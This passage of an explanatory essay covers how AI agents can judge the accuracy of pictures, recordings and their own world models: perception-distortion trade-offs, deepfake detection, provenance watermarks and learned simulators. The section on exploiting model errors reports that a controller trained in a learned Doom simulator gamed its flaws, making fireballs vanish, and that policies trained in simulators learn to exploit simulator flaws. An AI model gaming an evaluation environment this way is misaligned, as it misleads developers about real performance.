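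Scores for probabilities involve a similar choice. Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, compares truthlikeness with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the probability someone gives a claim and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). If we treat every possible number of planets as a separate answer, an agent certain that there are nine planets gets the same score as one certain that there are nine billion. James Joyce, who defends such scores, says that the better of two false beliefs usually leads to more true beliefs about other things, which the score will reflect. Graham Oddie disputes that this always produces the right ranking.

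### What an agent needs before it can call something distorted

Suppose the agent in the database example finds a table that is missing from its diagram. The agent has to know what the diagram is supposed to represent before calling it distorted. If the company drew the diagram for a different database, the missing table is not a mistake, though it is a good reason not to use the diagram here.

The agent also needs the diagram's key. The London Underground map uses colours for train lines, and its straight lines don't mean that the tracks are straight. Similarly, a database diagram may leave out temporary tables on purpose. The agent also needs a standard for judging the diagram, which depends on the task. A missing table of old invoices doesn't matter if the agent only has to count customers, but it could matter a great deal if the agent is about to delete customers and doing so also deletes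 their invoices.

Finally, the agent needs some information about the database that does not come from the diagram. It need not be complete, because the agent can estimate distortion from probabilities. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that nobody has added any tables since the diagram was drawn, a 30% chance that somebody has added two, and a 10% chance that somebody has added ten. The expected number of missing tables is

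0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.6

If the question is whether any table is missing, the relevant figure is the 40% chance that at least one is. If a single missing table could make a task go wrong, a check would be warranted even if the expected number of missing tables were much lower.

A check with a true result can still make an agent's beliefs less accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of somebody who believes that the solar system has either 7 planets or 100. When they learn that it has more than 7, they conclude that it has 100, which is much further from the true number, 8. Titelbaum (2010) argues in *Not Enough There There* that problems like Miller's affect any account of how to draw conclusions from evidence, because evidence alone does not contain enough information to favour some conclusions over others. An agent therefore needs something besides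 evidence, such as a view about which properties matter or which kinds of error are independent, and that view can be wrong too.

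## Looking real and being accurate

An agent that can't compare a picture with its target can't reliably judge the picture's accuracy by how realistic it looks. A photorealistic image can show a street that doesn't exist, and a rough pencil map can be accurate even though it looks like nothing a person would see. Making a picture more realistic sometimes makes it less accurate.

### Realism and habit

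Nelson Goodman denied that resemblance is enough to make something a picture of its subject, or that it makes a picture realistic. He held that the realistic way of depicting things is "simply the customary one". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017) explains that Goodman thought familiar pictures shape our judgements of resemblance, so those judgements can't be an independent test of the pictures.

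Critics reply that new techniques have often struck people as more realistic than the ones they grew up with, which could not happen if realism were only habit. Goodman may also overestimate how much art changes what people see. The Latin poet Prudentius, for example, described the spinning highlights on a chariot wheel many centuries before Velázquez painted them. Even if pictures do influence our judgements of resemblance, those judgements can still be sound, just as scientists can use observations to test theories even though theories influence what they observe.

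John Hyman argues that techniques become more realistic as they let artists depict a wider range of things accurately, such as water, satin or a person's mood. This seems closer to the truth than Goodman's view, but it is still about kinds of things rather than particular ones, so a painter can depict satin accurately in a picture of a dress that never existed.

Habit does seem to explain some mistakes by AI systems. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) gave Google's video model Lumiere the start of a video in which one ball hits another on a red pool table. Lumiere immediately turned the table green. Most pool tables are green, so the change arguably made the video look more typical, but it misrepresented this table.

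### The perception-distortion theorem

A blurred photograph could have come from many sharp originals, so any program that sharpens it has to guess. Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that such a program generally can't maximize both accuracy and realism.

Let X be the original picture, Y the damaged version and X̂ the restored version. Distortion is the average difference between X and X̂, written E[Δ(X, X̂)], where Δ is any distortion measure of the kind described earlier. Realism depends on how closely restored pictures as a group match the statistics of real ones. It is measured by d(p_X, p_X̂), the distance between the probability distributions of the original and restored pictures. A distance of zero means that nobody could tell the two groups apart. If d is the total variation distance (TV), the best possible observer can tell a restored picture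 from a real one with probability (1 + TV)/2, the same formula as for real and simulated databases.

For each level of distortion D, Blau and Michaeli ask how realistic the restored pictures can be:

P(D) = the smallest possible d(p_X, p_X̂) when E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

Let P(D) be the smallest possible difference, as measured by d, between the distribution of a program's output images and that of real images when average distortion is at most D. "The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff" proves that P(D) never rises as D increases, and that the curve is convex for most common choices of d. Where accuracy and realism conflict, the curve is therefore steepest at the lowest distortion, so a program that is already very accurate has to give up a lot of realism to become slightly more accurate.

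P(D) never rises as D increases, because allowing more distortion only gives the program more options. More importantly, no distortion measure can guarantee that the most accurate restorations will also look natural. A measure may achieve this for one kind of picture and one kind of damage. But if a single restoration method is best in that case, an arbitrarily small change in the pictures or the damage can stop the most accurate restorations from looking natural. If several methods tie for best, at least one produces unnatural results.

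For example, the estimate with the lowest average squared error is the average of all the possible originals, weighted by their probabilities. If a smudged digit could be a 3 or an 8, that average is a blur that looks like neither. A program could instead choose the most probable original. Blau and Michaeli tried this on noisy handwritten digits mixed with blank images. As they added noise, the program returned more and more blanks. Each blank was a possible original, but blanks became far more common in the output than they were among the originals.

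The conflict also appears with a single number. Suppose that X is the brightness of one point in a picture, measured from the average, and follows a normal distribution with variance 1. A sensor adds independent normal noise, also with variance 1, so its reading Y has variance 2. If the program multiplies the reading by a number a, the mean squared error is

(1 − a)² + a²

This is lowest, at 0.5, when a is one half. But Y/2 has a variance of only 2/4, or 0.5, which is half the natural variance. A picture restored this way looks too flat because its bright areas are too dark and its dark areas too bright.

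To restore the natural variance, the program can multiply Y by 1/√2, or about 0.707. This raises the error from 0.5 to 0.586, the lowest possible for an estimate with the natural distribution. The program could also pick at random from the plausible originals by adding new noise with a variance of 0.5 to Y/2. That also gives the right variance, but it doubles the error from 0.5 to 1.

| Estimate | Value if Y = 2 | Mean squared error | Variance |
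|---|---|---|---|
| Y/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y/√2 | 1.41 | 0.586 | 1 |
| Random draw from the plausible originals | mostly 0.3 to 1.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Random draw that ignores Y | mostly −1 to 1 | 2 | 1 |

The last three estimates are equally realistic, although the worst has more than three times the error of the best. An observer who saw a single value would be right only about 58% of the time about whether it came from Y/2 or was an original, but one who saw a thousand independent values would almost always be right.

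Blau and Michaeli prove that perfect realism never requires more than twice the lowest possible squared error. They also compared 16 programs for enlarging photographs to four times their size, and none did well on both realism and accuracy. The most natural-looking results had nearly twice the squared error of the most accurate ones, about what a random draw would produce.

An agent that reads a serial number from a photograph enlarged by a program should be wary of a sharp result, because a crisp 8 may be only one of several digits that fit the photograph. If the program can generate several restorations at random, the agent can compare them. If a digit changes from one restoration to the next, the photograph doesn't have enough detail to identify it.

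Compression involves a similar choice. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how Blau and Michaeli added a realism requirement to Shannon's theory of how much information a representation needs, which created a three-way trade-off between file size, accuracy and realism. A very small file can still produce a sharp picture if the program that opens it invents the missing detail.

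### Why a probable picture can look fake

Blau and Michaeli measure the realism of a large group of pictures, but an agent often has only one. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, argues that a picture's probability under a good statistical model of real pictures doesn't measure its realism.

Suppose a program simulates a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, which is about seven times as probable as any particular sequence with 51 heads. But anyone who saw 100 heads would suspect a bug. Similarly, models of natural images tend to give a completely flat image a high probability, even though such an image looks unrealistic.

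A sequence can be unrealistic even if its probability is typical rather than high. Every sequence of 100 fair coin flips has the same probability, so the probability of 100 heads is as typical as that of any other sequence. We could look for suspicious patterns instead, but we would need to decide which patterns count. Every sequence fits the pattern of being exactly that sequence, so a test for every possible pattern would reject them all.

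Theis's diagnosis is that these methods ask how probable the picture is if it came from the real source. We want to know how probable it is that it came from that source, which also depends on the alternatives. Theis proposes a "universal critic", which gives a picture x the score

U(x) = −log P(x) − K(x)

where P(x) is the picture's probability under the real source and K(x) is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A high score means that the picture is unrealistic.

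With logarithms to base 2, the first term for any sequence of 100 fair coin flips is 100 bits. If the shortest program that prints 100 heads takes 20 bits, the score for that sequence is 80. For a sequence with no pattern, the shortest program has to list the flips, which takes about 100 bits, so the score is close to zero.

The score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. It compares the real source with a mixture of every process a computer could carry out, giving more weight to simpler ones. The 100 heads are about 2^80 times as probable under this mixture as under a fair coin, mainly because "always print heads" is so simple.

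No program can calculate K(x) for every picture, so the universal critic can't be used directly, but approximations can work. Theis cites a 2020 study in which Joan Serrà and colleagues tried to detect pictures of a different kind from those a model had learned. Using the model's probabilities alone often failed, but comparing them with the picture's compressed file size, for example as a PNG, almost eliminated the problem.

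Even the ideal critic would miss some fakes. If a generator had memorised a set of real photographs and returned one of them, the critic would accept it, as would a person. More pictures make detection easier, because a generator that keeps repeating itself soon gives itself away. For a batch of B pictures, Theis shows that the critic's average score per picture is at least

evidence per picture − (length of the generator's description) / B

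Suppose each picture provides 100 bits of evidence on average, and describing the generator takes a million bits. The formula then guarantees a positive average score only for batches of more than 10,000 pictures.

The critic also never compares a picture with its target. A genuine photograph of the wrong street would pass.

### Videos that look real and break the laws of physics

In one test by Motamed and colleagues, the model Runway Gen 3 had to continue a video of a burning match moving down into a glass of water. In the model's continuation, a candle appeared as the flame touched the water, and the match lit it. Every frame looked realistic, but the sequence was impossible.

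The test was part of Physics-IQ, a benchmark built from 66 physical experiments, each filmed twice from three angles. Models receive the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of those seconds, and generate the next five seconds. The score depends on where, when and how much things move, and on how closely the pixels match those of the real video. A score of 100 means the generated video is as close to the real one as a second take of the same experiment.

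The best of eight video models scored 29.5 for physics. OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10.0, partly because it often cut to a new shot despite instructions not to. Yet its videos looked the most realistic. Shown a real video beside a generated one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro identified Sora's videos only 55.6% of the time, compared with up to 86.9% for other models' videos. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physics scores, though with only eight models they could have missed a moderate one.

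Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (*Physics-IQ Verified*, 2026) found that, of the benchmark's 198 videos that models had to continue, 69 had unclear or incorrect descriptions and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. They corrected these problems and changed the scoring formula, so new scores aren't directly comparable with old ones. Six newer models scored between about 25 and 35. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) nevertheless describes recent models as markedly better than those in the original study.

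Scores then rose quickly. *K2V* (O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, 2026) reports that FLUX 3 [large] had reached 51.1 on the corrected benchmark by November 2026. The researchers also had a language model work out what should happen and direct an image editor to make still frames for key moments, so that a video model, Wan2.2, only had to fill in the movement between them. This raised Wan2.2's score from 32.2 to 55.0.

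Physics-IQ partly measures fidelity to one recording. If a ball could plausibly roll either left or right, a video in which it rolls the other way loses points even if its physics is perfect. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoid this by comparing two objects in the same video. For example, two blocks of different mass that slide down identical ramps should reach the bottom together, because mass doesn't affect their acceleration. Nobody needs to know the size of the ramps or the speed of the film to check this. If F₁ and F₂ are two measurements that should be equal, the score is

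S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested six video generators on eight kinds of motion, including falling balls and swinging pendulums. All six scored around 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality, but none scored above 0.42 for physics. Two blocks that take 1 second and 1.5 seconds would get a physics score of 1 − 0.5/2.5, or 0.8. A score of 0.42 on a single comparison would mean that one block took nearly four times as long as the other.

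An agent could use such a test without knowing anything else about the scene. Clear violations would be good evidence that a video isn't a plain recording of what it seems to show. Passing would be weaker evidence that the video is real, and weaker still as generators improved. A video can also obey every law of physics and show an event that never happened.

### How well people and programs detect generated media

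Detectors often do very well on the collections of fakes that researchers use to develop them. The survey *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) lists one detector with an AUROC of around 99% on two such collections but about 80% on a third, gathered from the internet.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on material that people had shared or found suspicious in 2024. The material included 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The leading open-source detectors had a lower AUROC on this material than on earlier benchmarks, by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Commercial detectors did better but were less accurate than forensic analysts.

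Training detectors on the new material improved their accuracy. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, report that three open-source detectors retrained this way had reached accuracies of 61% to 69%, compared with 82% for the best commercial detector. They raised one of the three to 81% by choosing better training settings.

Reviews from July 2026 still report that deepfake detectors do much worse on material from the internet than in the laboratory. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that no commercial system has reached 90% accuracy on the 2024 material, and that the best detectors' accuracy fell towards chance on a collection of images that had fooled people. *VendorBench-100* (2026) reports that image detectors also do worse when a picture comes from a generator they weren't trained on, or has been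 resized or recompressed. Ordinary websites routinely resize and recompress genuine photographs.

Theis's argument helps explain this. A detector trained on the output of particular generators learns to tell real pictures from those alternatives. A new generator's output is a different alternative, so what the detector learned may not apply to it.

Most people do poorly too. Alexander Diel and colleagues combined the results of 56 papers in 2024 and found an average accuracy of about 55%, not clearly better than guessing.

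General multimodal models, which can process pictures or video as well as text, have had mixed results. Gemini 1.5 Pro's success depended heavily on which generator had made the video, and the reasons it gave were often unrelated to what the video showed. In a harder test by Thozhiyoor and colleagues, models had to spot violations of physics in simulated videos with no other visual flaws. The best model was right 67% of the time, and most were close to chance. An agent that uses such a model to inspect a video should therefore give the model's judgment little weight unless somebody has measured its accuracy on similar videos.

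Better detectors can't solve the problem completely, because even the best detector would do no better than chance against a perfect generator. An agent can still use outside knowledge. If it knows that a shop closed last year, it can doubt the date of a supposedly recent picture that shows the shop open, however realistic the picture looks.

### How a picture depends on its subject

Evidence of a picture's provenance (where it came from and how it has changed since) doesn't depend on how the picture looks. In 1984, the philosopher Kendall Walton gave a reason why provenance matters. Suppose an explorer returns from the jungle with a sketch of a dinosaur. The sketch would look the same if the explorer had hallucinated the dinosaur, because a sketch depends on what its maker believes. A photograph taken during the hallucination would show no dinosaur, because it depends on what was in front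 of the camera.

Walton concluded that we literally see things through photographs, as we do through a window. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Gregory Currie rejects this, while Dominic Lopes extends it to drawings and paintings. An agent only needs to know whether the picture would have been different if the scene had been different, which doesn't require settling that dispute.

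When a model generates an image from a written description, changes in the real object usually don't affect the image. Repainting a real house, for example, wouldn't change a generated picture of it. Many other pictures depend partly on what they show. When a phone sharpens a blurred photograph of a face, the outline may depend on the person in front of the lens, while the texture of the skin depends on the faces in the program's training data.

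Regina Rini argued in 2020 that recordings support our trust in what people say. A recording can correct a false account of an event, and the possibility that one exists discourages people from lying. Rini calls this an "epistemic backstop" and worries that convincing fakes will weaken it. They could do so without fooling anyone, because a person caught on film could say that the film was fake.

Rini's worry remains even though people have staged and retouched photographs since the nineteenth century, and viewers have always relied partly on whoever published them. If faking a recording used to take skill and money and now takes a sentence of instructions, a recording of unknown origin is weaker evidence than it was.

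### What signatures and watermarks can show

Digital signatures can provide some of the missing evidence. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching signed records to pictures, video and sound. A camera or editing program can record the device, the time and any edits, then sign this record along with a fingerprint of the file. If somebody later changes the file, the fingerprint no longer matches.

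A valid signature shows only that somebody used the private key, not that the record is true. A camera pointed at a screen could sign a photograph of a generated image, and its clock could be wrong. The agent also has to check the signature through a channel that a forger doesn't control, as with website certificates.

A missing digital signature is weak evidence that a picture is fake, because many cameras don't sign their pictures and websites often remove the signed records when people upload files.

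A watermark is a faint pattern that a generator adds to its output and that a matching program can detect later. Finding one is good evidence that a particular company's system produced or edited the file. A missing watermark is much weaker evidence that the file is a recording, because some generators don't add watermarks and people can damage or remove them. Even if 40% of generated pictures had a detectable watermark and no recordings did, finding none would raise the odds that a picture is a recording by a factor of only about 1.7.

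Watermarks can also cast doubt on genuine photographs. Somebody who wanted to discredit one could run it through a generator that made a tiny change and added its mark. The mark would correctly show that an AI system had processed the file, but the scene would still be real.

An authentic recording can still mislead. Suppose an agent that orders stock for a warehouse receives a signed photograph of an empty shelf. The camera is genuine, the time is correct and nobody has edited the picture, so the agent orders more goods. But a worker had moved the old stock to the next aisle that morning. The agent mistook an accurate photograph of one shelf for a picture of everything in the warehouse. It could discover this mistake from a photograph of the next aisle, but not from further checks of the file.

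## How closely an agent's own model matches its world

An agent with an accurate picture of a warehouse still needs a world model to predict what its actions will do there. Most neural networks have no separate component for this, so researchers have to work out whether a network has learned to model its world anyway, and how accurately.

### What it means for a network to contain a world model

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the term "world model" as "surprisingly ambiguous". Some researchers use it to mean a model that keeps track of the current state of the world, while others mean one that predicts what an action will change.

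In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define a model of the current state. Their example is a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner by turning camera images into motor commands. The network uses a world model if we can split its calculation into two stages, first from the image to the robot's position on a floor plan, then from that position to motor commands. They add conditions to exclude trivial cases, such as finding the robot's coordinates inside a network that already received them as input.

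Researchers can use a probe to look for the robot's position on the floor plan in the network's activations, then change those activations and see whether the robot moves as though it were somewhere else. They can also test behaviour alone, which works even if the developer keeps the network's internals secret.

### Why a capable agent must have a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

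- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- An action taken in a given state always has the same probability of leading to each possible next state.
- The agent can see the whole state, has at least two actions, and always makes the same choice when it has the same history and goal.
- For every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

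The number δ measures how far the agent may fall short, so an agent with δ = 0 is perfect. A goal can also include alternatives, such as "repair the machine or find an engineer", and the proof uses such goals to extract the model.

Suppose a "restore" command works 70% of the time, and we want to find this figure from the agent's choices. We have the agent press button A or button B and then run the command ten times. It achieves its goal if it pressed A and the command succeeds at most k times, or if it pressed B and the command succeeds more than k times. Its choice of button shows which outcome it treats as more likely.

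When k is 6, the chance of more than six successes is 65%, so a perfect agent presses B. When k is 7, the chance of at most seven successes is 62%, so it presses A. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives us an estimate of 70%. We can repeat this for every state, action and outcome to build a complete model of the environment without looking inside the agent.

A less capable agent gives a blurrier answer. If δ is 0.5, it may settle for an option with half the best available chance, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8. In general, if the true probability is p, the theorem guarantees that

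error ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the restore command, if an agent has δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 100 steps, its model must match the true probability to within about 0.07. With goals of up to 10,000 steps, the error is at most 0.007. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of 10,000 steps must still have the probability right to within about 0.02.

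The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If a command destroys a file once in 1,000 uses, the error limit for the agent with δ = 0.1 and 100-step goals is almost five times that probability. The agent could meet the theorem's standard of competence and still treat the accident as impossible.

Richens and colleagues also proved that the result fails for agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Such an agent can choose perfectly by knowing which action is best, without knowing how likely any outcome is. However, the method can work on agents that don't meet the theorem's conditions. In an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions, the researchers trained agents that failed completely at some goals, and still recovered the probabilities from them with a low average error.

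The theorem shows only that an agent's choices contain the information in its model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. It also applies only to the environment in which the agent is competent, so an agent competent only in a simulation must have a good model of the simulation, which may be a poor model of anything else. The rules of real environments also change, as when Railway began delaying deletions after the PocketOS accident.

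*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of the environment. To do well at goals about hidden states, an agent must therefore know how likely each hidden change is, even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes notes that such an agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has.

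The consequence doesn't follow if the goals concern only what the agent observes. An agent whose goal is to see the word "sent" after using a mail tool doesn't need to know whether anyone receives the mail. So developers who judge an agent by what appears on its screen can't use the theorem to conclude that it has a good model of what happens elsewhere.

### Valid taxi routes and an impossible map

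A well-known experiment seemed to show that a network could perform well with a very bad world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest". The networks never saw a map, but at least 96% of the routes they produced were valid. One network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

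Nearly every individual turn was legal too, but this is weak evidence of an internal map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

The researchers therefore tested whether each network allowed the same continuations after two routes that ended at the same intersection and had the same destination. The true map scores 1 on this test. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and one trained on random wandering scored 0.50. When the researchers drew the map implied by the wandering network's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They also drew a map from true routes with errors added at the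 network's own error rate. That map was much closer to Manhattan, so a few random errors couldn't explain the result.

The problem appeared in practice when the researchers replaced some of a network's chosen turns, each time with the legal turn it rated least likely. Replacing 1% of turns cut the shortest-route network's share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% cut it to 6%. The wandering network did far better, but with 75% of turns replaced, only about half of its routes were valid.

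Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the wandering network. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they changed the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to its destination, the network chose the correct turn from the new position in 93% of 200 sampled cases, compared with 8% when they used the encoding of a random intersection.

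The network sometimes confused one intersection with another. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in overlapping patterns of activation. Late in a long ride, when the destination is still far away, the pattern for the true intersection weakens and another can replace it, so the network may make a turn that is legal at the other intersection but not at the true one. Strengthening the correct pattern raised the share of ordinary test rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. It also raised success on the detour test from 63% to 72%, which still left many failures.

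This reply does not apply to the other networks. In the shortest-route network, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% of intersections. That network did combine good routes with a poor map. This is compatible with the theorem because the network was good at only one kind of goal, an uninterrupted trip.

The training method also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes networks trained to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn. In a network trained this way, Beckmann and colleagues could recover 95% of the streets they tested, compared with 82% in a network of the same size with ordinary training.

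### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts the movements of planets has learned why they move. They trained one on ten million simulated sequences, and its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect. They then trained it a little further to predict the force of gravity on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

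A network that had already learned something like Newton's law should need few examples to learn to predict forces, but this network predicted them poorly. For each of five samples of solar systems, the researchers searched for a formula to describe the network's predicted forces. They got five different formulas, all nonsense. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they applied the same search to a program that had the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

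*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the way the network received positions. Its designers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began with no information about which bins were neighbours. Training only partly corrected this, so a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds in the network's internal coordinates. The network could hardly calculate forces without reliable distances.

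Liu and colleagues trained new networks on ordinary numerical coordinates, adding noise so that the networks learned to recover from small errors. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could see. With 100 positions, a network's activations contained the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost exactly, but the forces less precisely. With only two positions, the reverse was true. The network that saw 100 positions made better long-range predictions.

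A network may lack Newton's law because it has learned a different correct description. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. In the new experiment, each planet orbited a fixed sun alone, so the two descriptions predict the same path and no number of such orbits could distinguish them. Their predictions would differ if a second heavy planet came near. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the Newtonian kind of model would work in such unfamiliar situations.

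### Models that are right only where it affects decisions

An agent may not need a correct description of its world at all. Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should spend it on whatever affects its decisions. To decide, many agents estimate the value of an action like this:

value of an action = immediate reward + γ × average value of the state it leads to

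Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A model is value equivalent to the real environment if this calculation gives the same results for both, for chosen sets of policies (rules for choosing actions) and ways to value states.

Suppose a delivery robot takes a corridor that leads to bay A or bay B with equal probability. Arriving at A is worth 10 and at B 20, so the corridor is worth 15 on average, ignoring γ. The robot's model predicts that the corridor always leads to bay C, which is also worth 15. This prediction is wrong every time, but the robot still values the corridor correctly.

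The building stays the same, but the robot's owner now gives it a parcel for somebody near bay B, so that A is worth 0, B is worth 20 and C is worth 5. The corridor is really worth 10, but its value under the robot's model is 5. If another route is worth 8 for certain, the robot will choose that route and do worse.

A value-equivalent model is faithful only for the goals and policies it was built for. Value equivalence becomes harder to satisfy as goals are added. Suppose one goal is to reach bay A, with A worth 1 and everything else worth 0. The average value then equals the probability of reaching A, so the model has to get that probability right. A model that is value equivalent for every such goal must get all these probabilities right, which fits the finding of Richens and colleagues that broad competence requires an accurate model.

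*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) treats MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as an example of this approach. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), MuZero's training corrects its predictions of rewards, values and good moves, but sets no target for its predictions of the next state. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that the model is less reliable for evaluating policies it has not seen. MuZero's search avoids much of this problem by favouring moves that its policy already rates highly, for which the model is more accurate.

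### Exploiting errors in a learned model

An agent that uses its model to search for the best plan will tend to choose plans that the model overestimates. Suppose it compares 100 plans that are all worth zero, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking plan will seem to be worth about 2.5 on average. With 10,000 plans, that rises to about 3.9, so searching more makes the prediction for the chosen plan worse even though the model is just as accurate.

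David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber demonstrated the problem in *World Models* (2018). They trained a network to imitate a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this imitation, which they called a dream, and tested it in the actual game. The score was the number of time steps the player survived, and an average above 750 counted as solving the task.

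They varied a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness the dream contains:

| Temperature | Average score in the dream | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The two controllers that scored highest in the dream did slightly worse in the game than random play, which scored 210. At low temperatures, the monsters in the dream hardly ever fired. Ha and Schmidhuber also saw a controller move in ways that made fireballs vanish as they formed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also describes this case.

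More randomness made these tricks less reliable. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the work, reports that controllers that did well at higher temperatures generally did better in the normal game too. But at a temperature of 1.30, the dream was so difficult that the controller learned less. Dream scores fell steadily as the temperature rose, so Ha and Schmidhuber had to test controllers in the actual game to find that 1.15 was the best setting.

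### Comparing learned simulators with real robots

Researchers now use much larger learned simulators to test robot control policies, because real trials are slow and expensive. A video model predicts what the robot's camera would show after each action, and a person or another AI model judges from the predicted video whether the robot completed its task.

*Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes two common ways to compare policies' success rates in a simulator with their real success rates. The Pearson correlation is close to 1 if the simulated rates rise with the real ones in roughly a straight line. A rank-violation score penalises the simulator for ranking two policies in the wrong order, with a larger penalty if their real success rates are far apart.

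A simulator can rank policies in the right order, and its predicted success rates can correlate perfectly with the real ones, even when the predictions are badly wrong. If three policies really succeed 10%, 30% and 50% of the time, and the simulator predicts 50%, 60% and 70%, the order is correct and the correlation is exactly 1. These predictions would be enough to choose the best of the three policies, but not to decide whether that policy was safe to use.

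*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that its simulator ranked policies correctly and imitated robot arm movements well, but had difficulty simulating how objects respond when a robot touches them. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 with real success rates, based on 20 real and 50 simulated trials of each policy. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 for six policies, each with 90 matched sessions. In that test, the simulator received the first camera view and the robot's whole sequence of actions, so the policies did not have to respond to images generated by the simulator.

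When these simulators are wrong, they often make the task too easy. Both simulators tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) did so, although that comparison used only five real trials for each policy and task. A policy that succeeds half the time has about a 19% chance of succeeding at most once in five trials.

*DreamTrue* (2026) reports one cause of error, which is that its baseline simulator often showed a robot completing a task after its grip had failed. The trend in the results implied that this simulator would report a success rate of about 9% for a policy that never succeeded. Further training cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The paper measured this error against a conventional physics simulator, so the test does not show how closely either version matches real robots.

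Small technical choices can also reverse a ranking. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared three policies on 17 tasks in five learned simulators. When the researchers reduced the computation for each prediction to two steps, the policy Octo scored higher than OpenVLA in the simulators that had learned only to reconstruct images, although OpenVLA does better on real robots. The order stayed correct in two simulators that had also learned how scenes change over time.

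A simulator's good test score applies only to the kinds of policies in the test. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator adjusted to familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation. Training a policy inside the simulator makes this more likely, because the training rewards the policy for exploiting any flaw that raises its simulated score. A developer who trains a policy this way would need new trials on a real robot, even if the simulator had predicted the results of earlier policies almost perfectly.

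## Whether an agent can check its model from the inside

Developers can test a learned simulator against a real robot because they have both. An agent at work usually has only its inputs and the model it uses to interpret them, so any check it makes may rely on the model it is trying to check.

### Testing a fuel gauge by reading it

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel illustrated this problem in 2000 with Roxanne, a driver who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows but has no idea whether it is reliable. She sees that the gauge reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. After repeating this at many fuel levels, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

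The gauge is in fact reliable, so all of her beliefs are true. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Each step of Roxanne's reasoning seems to meet this standard, so a reliabilist apparently has to accept that she now knows her gauge is reliable. Vogel took this as a reason to reject reliabilism.

Roxanne would have found a match every time even if the gauge had been broken, because she was comparing the gauge with itself. Each match therefore has a likelihood ratio of one, and even a thousand matches should not change her estimate of the gauge's reliability.

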